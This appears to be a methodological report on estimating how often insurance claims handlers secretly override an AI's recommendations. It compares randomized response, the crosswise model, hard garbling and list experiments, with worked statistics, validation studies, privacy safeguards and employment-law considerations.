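The estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.5% to 25.5%. If all 600 handlers had answered a direct question honestly and 20% had admitted the act, the standard error would have been 1.6 points. The die method would require about three times as many people to match that.

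If 120 of the 600 handlers have changed a claim's details, 100 of them say yes and 20 roll a 6 and say no. Of the other 480, 80 roll a 1 and say yes. So about 56% of the handlers who say yes have changed a claim's details, and the director can't tell which ones.

Even a survey of all 1,200 handlers would have a standard error of 1.6 points, because the same people would give a different number of yeses if the die rolls came out differently.

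If 20% of people did the act, randomized response with a die has a smaller total error than a direct question once about 12% of those who did it would deny it when asked directly. This holds only if everyone follows the instruction for their roll.

More privacy always means less precision. The table compares the designs for 600 respondents and a true rate of 20%, assuming everyone follows the instructions. The last column gives the chance that a person who gave the more incriminating answer did the act.

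| Design | Settings | Standard error | Chance that the person did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Everyone honest | 1.6 points | 100% |
| Unrelated question | 77.8% get the sensitive question, and half would say yes to the harmless one | 2.3 points | 67% |
| Crosswise model | Harmless trait of 15% | 2.6 points | 59% |
| Forced response | Forced yes 1/6, forced no 1/6 | 2.8 points | 56% |
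| Warner's spinner | *p* = 0.75 | 3.9 points | 43% |

The differences come from the settings rather than the designs themselves. A spinner with *p* = 5/6 would match the die exactly in both columns. The designs do differ in what people have to do, and most of the problems come from that.

### People who refuse to say yes

A handler who has never changed a claim's details rolls a 1. The instructions tell her to answer "yes" to a question about manipulating the AI, in a survey her employer is paying for. Because the roll could have required it, a "yes" doesn't prove she manipulated the AI, but it still looks like an admission, so she may say "no".

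Such refusals can greatly lower the estimate. In the worked example, 80 innocent handlers roll a number that requires them to say yes. If half of them refuse, the number of yes answers falls from 180 to 140 and the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. If all 80 refuse, the estimate is zero, even though 120 handlers did it and all of them followed the instructions. Any further refusals push the estimate below zero.

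*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments with real respondents. In most of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and in several it gave negative estimates. The researchers traced the problem to respondents' worry that an innocent answer would be taken as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable. A small change to the method, meant to ease the worry, reduced the problem.

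Other researchers have found the same reluctance. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, describe a 1982 experiment in which Edgell and colleagues rigged the randomizing device so they could see who disobeyed. Between 4% and 26% of respondents ignored an instruction to give an embarrassing answer. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, tried the method in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and concluded that respondents were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure.

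Some people also distrust the device. If the die is an animation on the survey page, a handler can't tell whether the company is recording her roll or whether the roll is random. A real die avoids this problem, but nobody can check that she rolled it. Hard garbling avoids the refusals by having the survey software switch the answers.

### People who answer at random

The crosswise model lets people answer without saying "yes" to something embarrassing, but its instructions are unusual. Some people pick an answer at random because they don't understand the instructions or can't be bothered to follow them. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, cite estimates of this group ranging from 12% to 30% of respondents.

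The crosswise model seems to produce more random answers than a direct question does, but they have the same effect, pulling the estimate toward 50%. With a share *c* of people choosing at random, the expected result is again

estimate = (1 − c)π* + c/2

Suppose 5% of handlers have opened AI recommendations only to look compliant, the harmless trait has a prevalence of 15%, and 10% of handlers answer at random. Those who follow the instructions answer "same" 81.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.85). The random answers lower the overall share to 78.35%, and the formula turns this into

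(0.7835 + 0.15 − 1)/(0.30 − 1) = 0.095

If the true rate is 5% and 10% of respondents answer at random, the estimate is 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. If 30% answer at random, it is 18.5%. Changing the harmless trait doesn't reduce this bias, because the bias doesn't depend on the trait's prevalence. At a true rate of 40%, 10% of random answers would add only one percentage point.

### Corrections and what they assume

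Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, devised a way to detect people who say "no" whatever the device tells them. Their version has forced yeses but no forced noes. The survey team splits the sample at random into two groups and gives them different chances of a forced yes, *p*₁ and *p*₂. People fall into three classes: those who did the act and follow the instructions (a share *t*), those who didn't do it and follow the instructions (*m*), and those who always say no (*r*). In each group the expected share of yeses is

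λ₁ = t + p₁m and λ₂ = t + p₂m

Two equations are enough to find the two unknowns:

m = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(p₂ − p₁), t = λ₁ − p₁m, r = 1 − t − m

In the simulated example, each group has 500 people, with *p*₁ = 0.75 and *p*₂ = 0.25. The first group gives 346 yeses (69.2%) and the second gives 127 (25.4%), so the estimates are 87.6% for *m*, 3.5% for *t* and 8.9% for *r*. The true shares in the simulated population were 3.7% who did it and followed the instructions and 9.9% who always said no.

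The method can't determine how many of the 8.9% did the act, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of them did, to 12.4%, if all of them did. It also assumes that almost nobody always says yes, and that the same share of people refuse in both groups. The second assumption may well be false, because someone who faces a forced yes three times out of four has more occasions to refuse. Even with 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the 3.5% estimate is 3.1 percentage points.

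Another correction uses each person's answers to several questions. Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2010) describes how Ulf Böckenholt and Peter van der Heijden applied it to surveys of 1,760 and 840 Dutch disability benefit claimants. The claimants answered six questions about breaking benefit rules, for example by taking paid work without reporting it. They clicked to roll two electronic dice, then answered "yes" if the total was 2, 3 or 4, "no" if it was 11 or 12, and truthfully otherwise.

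The dice should force a "yes" one time in six. If no claimant had broken a rule and each rolled again for every question, about a third would have answered "no" to all six. Böckenholt and van der Heijden found more "no" answers than their model predicted and classed about 13% of respondents as "self-protective", meaning that they did not answer as instructed. Allowing for these respondents raised the estimates of rule-breaking by 6% to 70%, depending on the question, and the new estimates ranged from 3% to 16%. In a related study that asked people directly, about 55% were self-protective, which suggests that the dice made many people more honest.

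This is one of the closer parallels to the insurer's case, since the claimants were hiding broken rules from an organization that could penalize them. But the correction relies on a statistical model of how honest people answer a set of questions, so an insurer with only one question can't use it. The data also can't show what the self-protective group had done.

For random answers in the crosswise model, Atsusaka and Stevenson add an anchor question, a second crosswise pair whose sensitive statement has a known prevalence. The insurer could use one that is true of nobody, such as "I have worked for this company for more than 70 years". Any estimate above zero then comes from people who didn't follow the instructions. If the anchor comes out at 5%, the share answering at random is twice that, or 10%, and the correction is

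(0.095 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.05

which is the true rate in the example above. For this to work, people must answer at random equally often on both questions, and those who do must be about as likely as everyone else to have done the act. With 600 handlers the corrected 5% would have a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so the insurer couldn't rule out zero.

Atsusaka and Stevenson regard the alternatives as weaker. Researchers can drop everyone who fails a comprehension check, but this gives a correct estimate only if attentiveness is unrelated to the act. They can also use a direct question to detect random answers, but this requires people to answer that question attentively and honestly, and if they did, the crosswise model would be unnecessary.

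### Why a higher estimate can be a worse one

Researchers usually test these methods by comparing them with a direct question. They assume that if people hide an act, the method that finds more of it is closer to the truth. They call this the "more is better" criterion.

Treating a higher estimate as more accurate assumes that false denials are the only possible error. Random answers also raise the estimate for any act with a true rate below 50%, so a crosswise survey can pass this test by confusing people, without making anyone more honest. Some people may also want to claim the act falsely. In an office where handlers boast of working without the AI, a method that made people more honest would give a lower figure.

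*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) collected 32 studies that compared randomized response with other ways of asking. Randomized response gave the preferred estimate, usually the higher one, for about three quarters of 226 items, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics. More honest answers would produce this pattern, but random answers might too, if the most sensitive acts are also the rarest.

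Their other meta-analysis covered six studies in which the researchers knew what each respondent had done. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response, against 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on paper questionnaires and 62% in computer-assisted self-interviews. Each of the last three figures comes from a single comparison. The face-to-face figure is the best supported, but its four-point difference from randomized response is well within the margin of error. In a Dutch study, randomized response cut wrong answers from at least 75% to just over half. In two of the other studies, it did worse than face-to-face interviews. Every respondent in the six studies had the sensitive trait, so none of the studies could detect a false admission.

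*A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) covers 141 items from 33 publications. Crosswise estimates were on average 4.88 percentage points higher than direct ones, with a confidence interval of 4.56 to 5.21. The average is precise, but the difference could come from more honest answers or from random ones. At a true rate of 10%, random answers from 12% of respondents would raise the crosswise estimate by 4.8 points without any gain in honesty.

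One of their findings suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation. The difference was smaller in general populations than among highly educated groups such as students, who should find the instructions easier. Perhaps students trust the method more, or had more to hide on the topics researchers asked them about. Schnell and Thomas doubt that the crosswise model improves estimates much in the general population, and the staff of a claims department are probably more like the general population than like students.

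A better test compares the estimate with a known total. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an anti-abortion measure, and researchers later surveyed people who had voted. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the sample had voted no, but only 40% said so when asked directly. Atsusaka and Stevenson report that randomized response came closest to the true figure among the indirect methods in that study. But an estimate can match the true total even when individual answers are wrong, because false denials and false admissions can cancel out, so the most informative studies also check for false admissions.

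### Tests that can catch false admissions

Walzenbach and Hinz tested the crosswise model on a behavior people like to claim, rather than one they want to hide. They asked residents of Konstanz, Germany, whether they had donated blood in the past 12 months, 485 of them directly and 855 through the crosswise model. The estimated share of donors was 11.1% with direct questioning and 18.1% with the crosswise model. If some people falsely claim to be donors, a method that makes them answer honestly should produce a lower figure than direct questioning. Random answers from 18% of the crosswise group would be enough to explain the difference, even if every direct answer was true.

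Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, asked 1,685 members of a German online panel some questions to which almost nobody should say yes. They asked whether people had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is very rare in Germany. Of about 550 people asked directly, none reported a transplant and two reported the disease. With the crosswise model, the estimated rates were 8% and 5%.

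Höglinger and Diekmann also checked answers about a school-leaving certificate against what the same people had reported earlier. About 7% of those who should have answered no were counted as yes, but false denials offset these false positives almost exactly, so the overall estimate looked accurate. They couldn't find a single cause of the false positives, though hurried reading of the instructions and some poorly chosen harmless questions each seemed to explain some of them.

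The most thorough test is Höglinger and Jann's. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and let them play a dice game for a $2 bonus. After excluding people who failed a screening question or didn't roll the die, they analyzed 6,152. Each person played one of two games:

- In the prediction game, players silently guessed a roll and then reported whether they had guessed right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but only one in six should win, so the excess of winners gave the cheating rate, about 25%.
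- In the roll-a-six game, players won if they rolled a six. The website recorded the roll, which players could easily have suspected, and about 5% cheated.

Later in the survey, each player answered a question about whether they had reported honestly, in one of four randomly assigned formats: direct, forced response, unrelated question or crosswise.

In the prediction game, only 10% of cheats admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated question reached 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the crosswise model, 28% of cheats admitted it, but 10.7% of honest players were also counted as cheats. Its overall estimate of about 15% was the closest to the true 25%, so it ranked well ahead of the other methods by the "more is better" criterion. But because honest players outnumbered cheats three to one, about 8 of those 15 percentage points came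 from honest players wrongly counted as cheats, and only 7 came from actual cheats.

The problem was clearer in the roll-a-six game. The direct question and the unrelated question both correctly estimated that about 5% of people had cheated. Forced response gave an estimate slightly below zero. The crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points, with a false positive rate of 11.9%. About 70% of cheaters confessed when asked directly, more than under any of the indirect methods, although the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that people who thought the researchers could check their answer felt obliged to be honest, and that randomized response gave them a safe way to lie.

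If the crosswise model performed at the insurer as it did in the prediction game, its estimate would barely change with the true rate of manipulation. It would give about 12% if 5% of handlers manipulated inputs and about 16% if 30% did, so a director who tracked the estimate from year to year could miss a sixfold increase.

These were anonymous online workers with $2 at stake, and Höglinger and Jann caution that other versions of the methods might do better. A handler who risks her job has far more reason to lie when asked directly than those workers did. But she also has more reason to refuse a forced yes, so it isn't obvious that higher stakes favor randomized response. If the insurer tries the crosswise model, it should include at least one statement that is true of nobody and ask some handlers the question directly. *When to Protect* describes how to combine crosswise and direct answers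 to judge whether the protection was needed.

### No application to AI at work so far

No published study appears to have used randomized response to measure how people use AI at work, or how often they refuse to use it. All the validation evidence above comes from other behavior, such as benefit fraud, voting and cheating at dice. It shows how people react to the instructions, but not how common covert noncompliance with AI is.

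Researchers who study hidden AI use have chosen methods other than randomized response. Sehgal and colleagues used list experiments with online research workers. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot survey of a Georgia Tech class of about 120 students, asked students how often they had cheated with AI so that nobody had to answer yes or no. This wording is gentler, but each answer is still as revealing as a yes or no would be.

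The most closely related method puts the randomization in the AI instead of the survey. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) introduces a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in AI-generated text, that reveals how much of a large batch of texts came from the AI without identifying any individual text as AI-generated. A secret key sorts every possible text into green or red. The system always returns a green text from the model, but it returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise tries again, up to a set number of attempts. This makes texts from the AI green a little more often than texts from people, so the share of green texts in the batch shows how many came from the AI.

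A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no text can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with the watermark as without it. The insurer's die is less private by this measure, because a handler who did the act is five times as likely to say "yes" as one who didn't. On a standard collection of web text, Han and Hashimoto's estimates at ε = 1 had a typical error of about 4 percentage points. With only 100 essays and the weaker protection of ε = 2, the error was about 11 points.

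Han and Hashimoto designed their method to measure how much people use AI. It doesn't require anyone to follow instructions or trust a die, so it avoids the recurring failures of randomized response. An insurer that required handlers to draft decision letters with its AI could use the method to estimate the share of letters written without the AI. But if a handler used the AI and then rewrote its draft in her own words, her letter could be wrongly counted as written without the AI.

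## Surveying staff who fear retaliation

An employer that surveys its own employees can punish them for their answers, and it may ask the same questions again next year. By then, staff will have heard whether anyone who said "yes" the first time got into trouble.

### How randomized response unravels

In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) predict on theoretical grounds that randomized response works no better than a direct question when staff fear retaliation.

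An innocent handler gains nothing by saying "yes" when the die requires it, and nobody can see whether she obeys, so in theory every innocent handler says "no". Then only handlers who changed a claim's details and are willing to admit it say "yes". The director can work this out too, so she treats every "yes" as an admission. A handler who changed a claim's details therefore faces the same choice as with a direct question, and she lies if she would have lied when asked directly.

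This can happen gradually. When a few innocent people answer "no" even though their die roll requires a "yes", a "yes" becomes a little more incriminating, which gives the next person more reason to answer "no" too. The method might work reasonably well in a first survey but not at all by the third.

### How hard garbling works

Hard garbling takes the die away from the respondent. She answers "yes" or "no", and the survey software turns a random share of the "no" answers into "yes" before storing them. It never changes a "yes". If *s* is the share of "no" answers it flips and λ is the share of answers recorded as "yes", then

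estimate = (λ − s)/(1 − s)

chance that a recorded "yes" was a real one = estimate/λ

Suppose 600 handlers answer, the software flips 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and it records 168 yeses, or 28%. The estimate is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10%. So about 60 handlers said "yes" and the software flipped the answers of 108 others. If the software records a "yes", there is only a 36% chance that the person said "yes". The 10% is the share who admitted the act, so it's still too low if some people who did it said "no".

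The noise doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, so it still protects a handler who truthfully answers "yes" when everyone else answers "no". If all 600 handlers said "no", the software would still record about 120 of their answers as "yes". If one of them then decided to tell the truth, there would be less than a 1% chance that any given "yes" was hers.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, express the respondent's choice as an inequality. In a simplified form, someone with something to report says "yes" if

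B ≥ (1 − s) × C × q

where *B* is what she gains from telling the truth, *C* is the cost she expects if people know her "yes" was real, and *q* is the chance that a recorded "yes" was real. (This assumes the cost rises in proportion to *q*.) Say that honesty is worth 3 to a handler and a certain admission would cost her 10. With a direct question, *s* is 0 and *q* is 1, so she compares 3 with 10 and lies. With hard garbling, she compares 3 with 0.8 × 10 × 0.36, or 2.9, and tells the truth. Most of the change comes from the lower *q*. The factor (1 − *s*) appears because "no" is no longer entirely safe either, since the software may record it as "yes" anyway.

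### Precision and repeated surveys

If the software flips each answer independently, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for a direct question answered honestly. Most of the extra noise comes from not knowing exactly how many answers the software flipped. *Blocked* garbling fixes that number in advance, for example by assigning an automatic "yes" to exactly two people in every ten, whatever they say. This reduces the standard error to about 1.4 points. Randomized response can't fix the number in advance, because nobody controls how many people roll a 1.

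Blocking gives people less protection if the data leak. Anyone who knows that a team of ten had two automatic yeses, and sees three yeses recorded, knows that at least one person on that team said "yes".

Repeating the survey also weakens the protection. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for the same 10% of handlers every time, and the software draws new flips for each survey. If a handler has two recorded yeses, there is a 74% chance that their true answer is "yes". With three, the chance is 93%. The simplest safeguard is to store nothing that links one year's answers to the next.

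### The laboratory test

Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory in 2015 with 720 undergraduates at the University of Lausanne. They ran 36 sessions, six for each treatment. The students interacted anonymously and earned about 37 Swiss francs on average for 90 minutes.

In a 2019 working paper, Chassang and Zehnder found that hard garbling got more information out of respondents than direct questions, as the theory predicted. But randomized response worked better than expected, apparently because people did not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. Some players also made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimated effect of each survey method. When players could learn from other people's experience, their behavior moved toward the theory's prediction. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organizations can't rely on randomized response for regular use.

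*Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) also found that randomized response produced more truthful answers in the laboratory. Both results suggest that unraveling takes time and informal talk among respondents, which most workplaces have, unlike most one-off experiments.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a garment manufacturer that had more than 25,000 workers and whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. The researchers tried to recruit 3,578 workers at two plants by phone and surveyed 2,245 of them (63%). They could not reach most of the others, probably because the company's phone numbers were out of date. Respondents had 6.7 years of schooling on average, and about 81% were women.

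Each worker answered three questions about whether their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harassed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey:

- *Hard garbling*, with 20% of answers assigned an automatic "yes" in blocks of ten. The interviewer explained that a "yes" would always count as one, that a "no" sometimes would too, and that nobody who said "yes" would be the only one.
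- *Rapport building*, in which the interviewer chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions.
- *Fewer identifying questions*, leaving out the worker's production line and supervisor's name.

During quality checks, the researchers found that one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, and they dropped all 101 of that interviewer's surveys.

| Act by the supervisor | Reported under a direct question | Added by hard garbling | Relative increase | Added if everyone who misunderstood the method counts as "no" |
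|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 3.6 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 3.8 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 3.7 points |

The direct rates come from workers who got neither rapport building nor the shorter set of identifying questions. Rapport building had no significant effect overall. It may have helped with women and backfired with men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the identifying questions raised reports of physical harassment by about 3 points, at the edge of statistical significance, and had no detectable effect on the other two. Some evidence suggested that both features helped when combined with hard garbling, which makes sense if people have to trust the survey team before they believe its account of the software.

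Hard garbling raised the reported rates of all three acts by nearly the same number of percentage points, though the relative increases were very different. Workers who misunderstood the method and answered at random could produce that pattern. If 9% of workers had done so, they would have added about 4 points to each of the rarer acts and slightly less to threats. The researchers asked two true-or-false questions about how garbling works, and 8.8% of workers got at least one wrong. But counting all of these workers as "no" removed only about a seventh to a quarter of the increase. It would have removed nearly all of the increase if they had been answering at random. Confusion therefore seems to explain a small part of the effect.

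A second worry is that the script for hard garbling told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem. This reassurance, rather than the flips, may have led them to report more. To check, the researchers followed the three questions by asking everyone directly about supervisors who blocked requests for leave. Workers who had just answered under hard garbling were no more likely to say "yes," so the script had not simply made them more trusting. But because this question was direct, the answers can't show whether garbling itself produces false reports. The researchers also had no independent record of who had been harassed, so the case for hard garbling still rests partly on the assumption that more reports are better.

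*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main result held up in a community survey and a pilot. It also describes a larger experiment with 5,377 workers that addresses both worries by giving all groups closely matched assurances of safety and comparing flipping 20% of answers with flipping only 1%. If 10% of workers said "yes", a recorded "yes" would be real 92% of the time at the 1% rate and 36% of the time at the 20% rate, so people who understand the method have much more reason to speak up at 20%. The survey also asks whether an accident at the factory has killed anyone, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports. Boudreau's registry entry (2026) listed no results in January 2026.

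### From reporting a supervisor to confessing

The garment workers reported what someone else had done to them, whereas a handler who admits to silent overrides is reporting her own conduct. No published study appears to have tried hard garbling in a survey of employees' own rule-breaking.

The inequality shows why the method might not work for handlers. A harassed worker gains something by speaking up, because she wants the harassment to stop. A handler who has found a way around the AI may gain nothing by saying so, and if *B* is zero, she lies at any flip rate below 100% as long as she expects some harm from admitting it. Hard garbling reduces that expected harm but doesn't give her a reason to answer honestly. The insurer could give her one by promising to review the rule if the estimate is high, provided that it means to keep the promise.

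In Bangladesh, workers feared their supervisors, and the senior managers who wanted the answers were at least potential allies. At the insurer, however, handlers fear the director who wants the answers. They also have to take her word, or her contractor's, that the software flips answers and doesn't keep the originals.

A worker can use a garbled survey to falsely accuse a supervisor, but few people would falsely accuse themselves in a self-report. The exception is an office like the insurer's northern one, where working without the AI is something to boast about.

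Innocent handlers face a different risk. In the worked example, the software turns 108 truthful "no" answers into apparent admissions of breaking a rule. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that this harmed the garment workers. They were no more likely to drop out of a second survey two weeks later and reported no worse mental health or job satisfaction, but their employer did not act on individual reports. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) says that such noisy data can justify mild steps, such as sending a manager to training, but not firing anyone without further investigation. It also says that everyone in the organization should know how the system works.

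As with the crosswise model, the insurer should ask a random half of its handlers directly and include a statement that is true of nobody. If garbling raises the estimate for silent overrides but not for the impossible statement, it is probably making people more honest.

### Protections for surveys and logs

*An outside party should hold the data.* In Bangladesh, a research institute at BRAC University made all the calls, outside working hours and when the worker could talk in private, but the interviewer still heard each real answer. With an online form, the software can flip the answer on the handler's own phone, so the real answer never leaves the phone. Logs are harder to protect because the insurer already has them. The insurer can give an outside analyst a copy with codes in place of names and agree to receive only totals, but it could still search the original logs itself.

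*The published results should not cover small teams.* If all five members of a team admit a silent override in a direct survey, publishing the team's figure exposes each of them. Publishing totals for a department and for all but one of its teams also exposes them, because readers can subtract to get the missing team's figure. With hard garbling, the insurer would lose little information by leaving small teams out, since an estimate of 10% for a team of eight would have a standard error of about 20 points. The insurer can still learn about teams without naming any. Boudreau and colleagues did this when they estimated that 40% of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. The insurer could use the same approach to find out whether silent overrides are concentrated in a few teams.

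*The company first has to ban disciplinary use of the data in writing.* The ban should cover the survey answers and anything an analyst finds in the logs, and it should say who can see the data and when they will delete it. It probably needs exceptions, because an insurer can't ignore a handler who pays false claims to a relative. Handlers should know the exceptions before they answer. For logs, the ban matters more than any technical measure, since the company could identify people from them if it wanted to.

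Staff representatives should help design the study. They know which questions sound like traps, and employees are more likely to believe a promise from someone who doesn't work for the director. If the representatives co-sign the ban on retaliation, they can also object when a manager breaks it.

*Someone independent should review the ethics.* Boards at three universities reviewed the Bangladesh experiment. A company that studies its own staff may not need a board's review, so it should ask a university partner or an outside committee to review the plan. The reviewers should examine consent closely. Under the plan for the larger Bangladesh experiment, interviewers tell workers that participation is voluntary and ask for consent before starting, because workers may feel they owe it to their factory to take part. A handler can refuse a survey this way but can't realistically opt out of the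 claims log.

### What the law requires

The EU, the UK and New York State all allow employers to study how staff use a computer system, but on very different terms. In 2025 the UK amended its data-protection law and the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's, so the insurer should have a lawyer check the law in force before it starts.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any record that someone can tie to a person. That includes a log that replaces names with codes, if the company keeps the key, and a garbled "yes" stored next to a handler's name. The employer must have a legal basis, tell staff what the data are for, and collect no more than that purpose requires. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so consent is usually a poor basis for analyzing logs. If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk,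 the employer must assess its impact before starting. Member states can add their own workplace rules. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of codetermination over technical systems that monitor employees' behavior or performance. The EU's AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, which would generally include software that scores each handler for likely noncompliance.

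UK law still resembles the GDPR. In guidance published in 2023, the UK's data-protection regulator advised employers to seek the views of workers or their representatives when planning to monitor them, and to monitor covertly only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Under this guidance, an insurer would struggle to justify secretly searching named handlers' logs for silent overrides.

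New York requires much less. Since May 2022, private employers that monitor phone, email or internet use have had to tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgment and post a notice where staff can see it. The maximum penalty rises from $500 for a first offense to $3,000 for a third. Employers don't have to show that the monitoring is necessary or consult anyone. The law's wording is broad, so an employer that logs the use of an online AI tool should assume that it applies.

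### Is the research itself surveillance?

Handlers hide silent overrides on purpose. A critic could say that studying them lets management see into the last part of the job that handlers still control, and that a promise of anonymity doesn't solve this problem. Even if the director never learns any names, she may respond to an estimate of 30% by connecting the AI to the payment system so that nobody can override it silently again. That would affect every handler, including those who used silent overrides to protect claimants from the AI's mistakes.

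One reply is that hard garbling prevents the company from telling who did what, which is the information surveillance depends on. This addresses the worry about individual punishment but not the worry about the group.

A better reply is that leaving noncompliance uncounted also harms people. If handlers silently correct the AI, their good decisions appear in the log as the AI's, and the company may give it more authority because of that record. Counting can also help staff directly by exposing a bad rule, such as the query quota at the Chinese medical-device company. Whether the insurer's handlers would benefit depends on what the director does with the number, so she should agree with their representatives beforehand which results would lead her to change the rule.

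Neither reply helps much with a study of named logs. The company can still identify people, and handlers who know they are being studied may change how they work. Keeping the study secret would avoid that reaction, but the critic's objection would then be correct. Handlers' own views should count too. The larger Bangladesh experiment asks workers whether they would prefer direct or garbled questions in future, and at which flip rate. The insurer could ask its handlers the same thing before choosing a method.

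## List experiments

In a list experiment, handlers only have to count, whereas randomized response requires them to follow the result of a die roll and hard garbling requires them to trust software. The survey team splits the sample at random into two groups, shows each group a list of statements, and asks each person how many are true, but not which ones. One group's list has an extra, sensitive statement. If everyone counts honestly, that group's average should be higher by the share of people for whom the extra statement is true. Blair and colleagues trace the method, also called the item count technique or the unmatched count technique, to a 1984 dissertation by Judith Droitcour Miller.

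A first draft for the insurer might look like this. Both groups answer the question "How many of these statements are true of you?"

| Short list | Long list |
|---|---|
| In the past month I helped a colleague with a claim that wasn't mine | In the past month I helped a colleague with a claim that wasn't mine |
| In the past month I usually ate lunch at my desk | In the past month I usually ate lunch at my desk |
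| | In the past month I settled a claim differently from the AI's recommendation without recording it |
| In the past month I talked about my work with a friend outside the company | In the past month I talked about my work with a friend outside the company |
| In the past month I read a book about insurance | In the past month I read a book about insurance |

### The estimate and its precision

If *s* is the standard deviation of the counts in a group and *n* is the number of people in it, then

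estimate = mean count on the long list − mean count on the short list

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Suppose 1,000 handlers answer, 500 in each group:

| Statements true | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 45 |
| 1 | 200 | 205 |
| 2 | 165 | 175 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | – | 0 |
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.58 |

The estimate is 1.58 − 1.40 = 0.18, or 18%. The standard deviation is about 0.9 in both groups, so the standard error is √(0.81/500 + 0.81/500), or 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so the director could not tell whether the problem is minor or major.

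A margin of error of 5 points would take 2 × (1.96 × 0.9/0.05)², or about 2,500 people per group. The insurer employs 1,200 handlers, so even if all of them answered, the margin would be about 10 points. Comparing the northern and southern offices would be useful only if they differed greatly, because the difference between their estimates would have a margin of about 20 points.

List experiments are imprecise because half the sample never sees the sensitive statement, and the harmless statements add noise to everyone's answers. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question. It would need 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

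In return, each answer reveals little about the person who gave it. In the table, 280 people have at most one true statement on the short list and 250 on the long list. If everyone counted honestly, the sensitive statement moved about 30 people from one to two. So about 30 (17%) of the 175 handlers who answered "2" on the long list had silently overridden the AI, compared with 31% of those who answered "3". A "yes" was more incriminating in the earlier examples, at 56% with the die and 36% with hard garbling.

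The estimate depends on two assumptions, which *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) calls "no liars" and "no design effect". The first is that people whose list includes the sensitive statement count it truthfully. The second is that including it does not change how many of the other statements they count. People can answer falsely about the other statements without biasing the estimate, as long as they would give the same false answers on either list.

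### Choosing the harmless statements

The draft can underestimate silent overrides when a handler's truthful count would reveal one. On the short list, 80 people answer "0", but on the long list only 45 do, so about 35 handlers have silently overridden the AI and have no other true statement to count. Their truthful answer is "1", but a handler who thinks few people would count any of the harmless statements may feel that "1" is a confession and answer "0" instead. If 20 of the 35 did so, the estimate would fall from 18% to 14%. This is a *floor effect*. A *ceiling effect* can occur when all five statements are true for a handler, because she must either expose herself by answering "5" or lie and answer "4".

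The usual advice is to include one statement that is true of nearly everyone, one that is true of very few people, and two that are seldom true of the same person. The common and rare statements limit floor and ceiling effects, because few people will count none or all of the four. The opposed pair reduces noise, because most people will count exactly one of the two. Boring and Delfgaauw (2024) followed this advice in a survey of workers, reported in *Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies*. They first tested their statements on 167 people and changed some as a result.

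The insurer could keep the lunch and book statements and replace the other two:

- "A claimant thanked me" (true of 95% of handlers)
- "I usually ate lunch at my desk" (40%)
- "I usually ate lunch with colleagues" (45%, with 5% doing both and 20% neither)
- "I read a book about insurance" (15%)

If the statements are otherwise unrelated, the share of handlers for whom none is true would be below 1%, as would the share for whom all four are true. With 500 people per group, the margin of error falls from 11 points to 8.6, but a margin of 5 points would still require about 1,460 people per group.

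Some of that precision comes from giving handlers less privacy. Most would now count exactly two harmless statements, so a "3" on the long list would reveal more about the person who gave it. About 49% of handlers who answered "3" would have silently overridden the AI, compared with 31% on the draft list.

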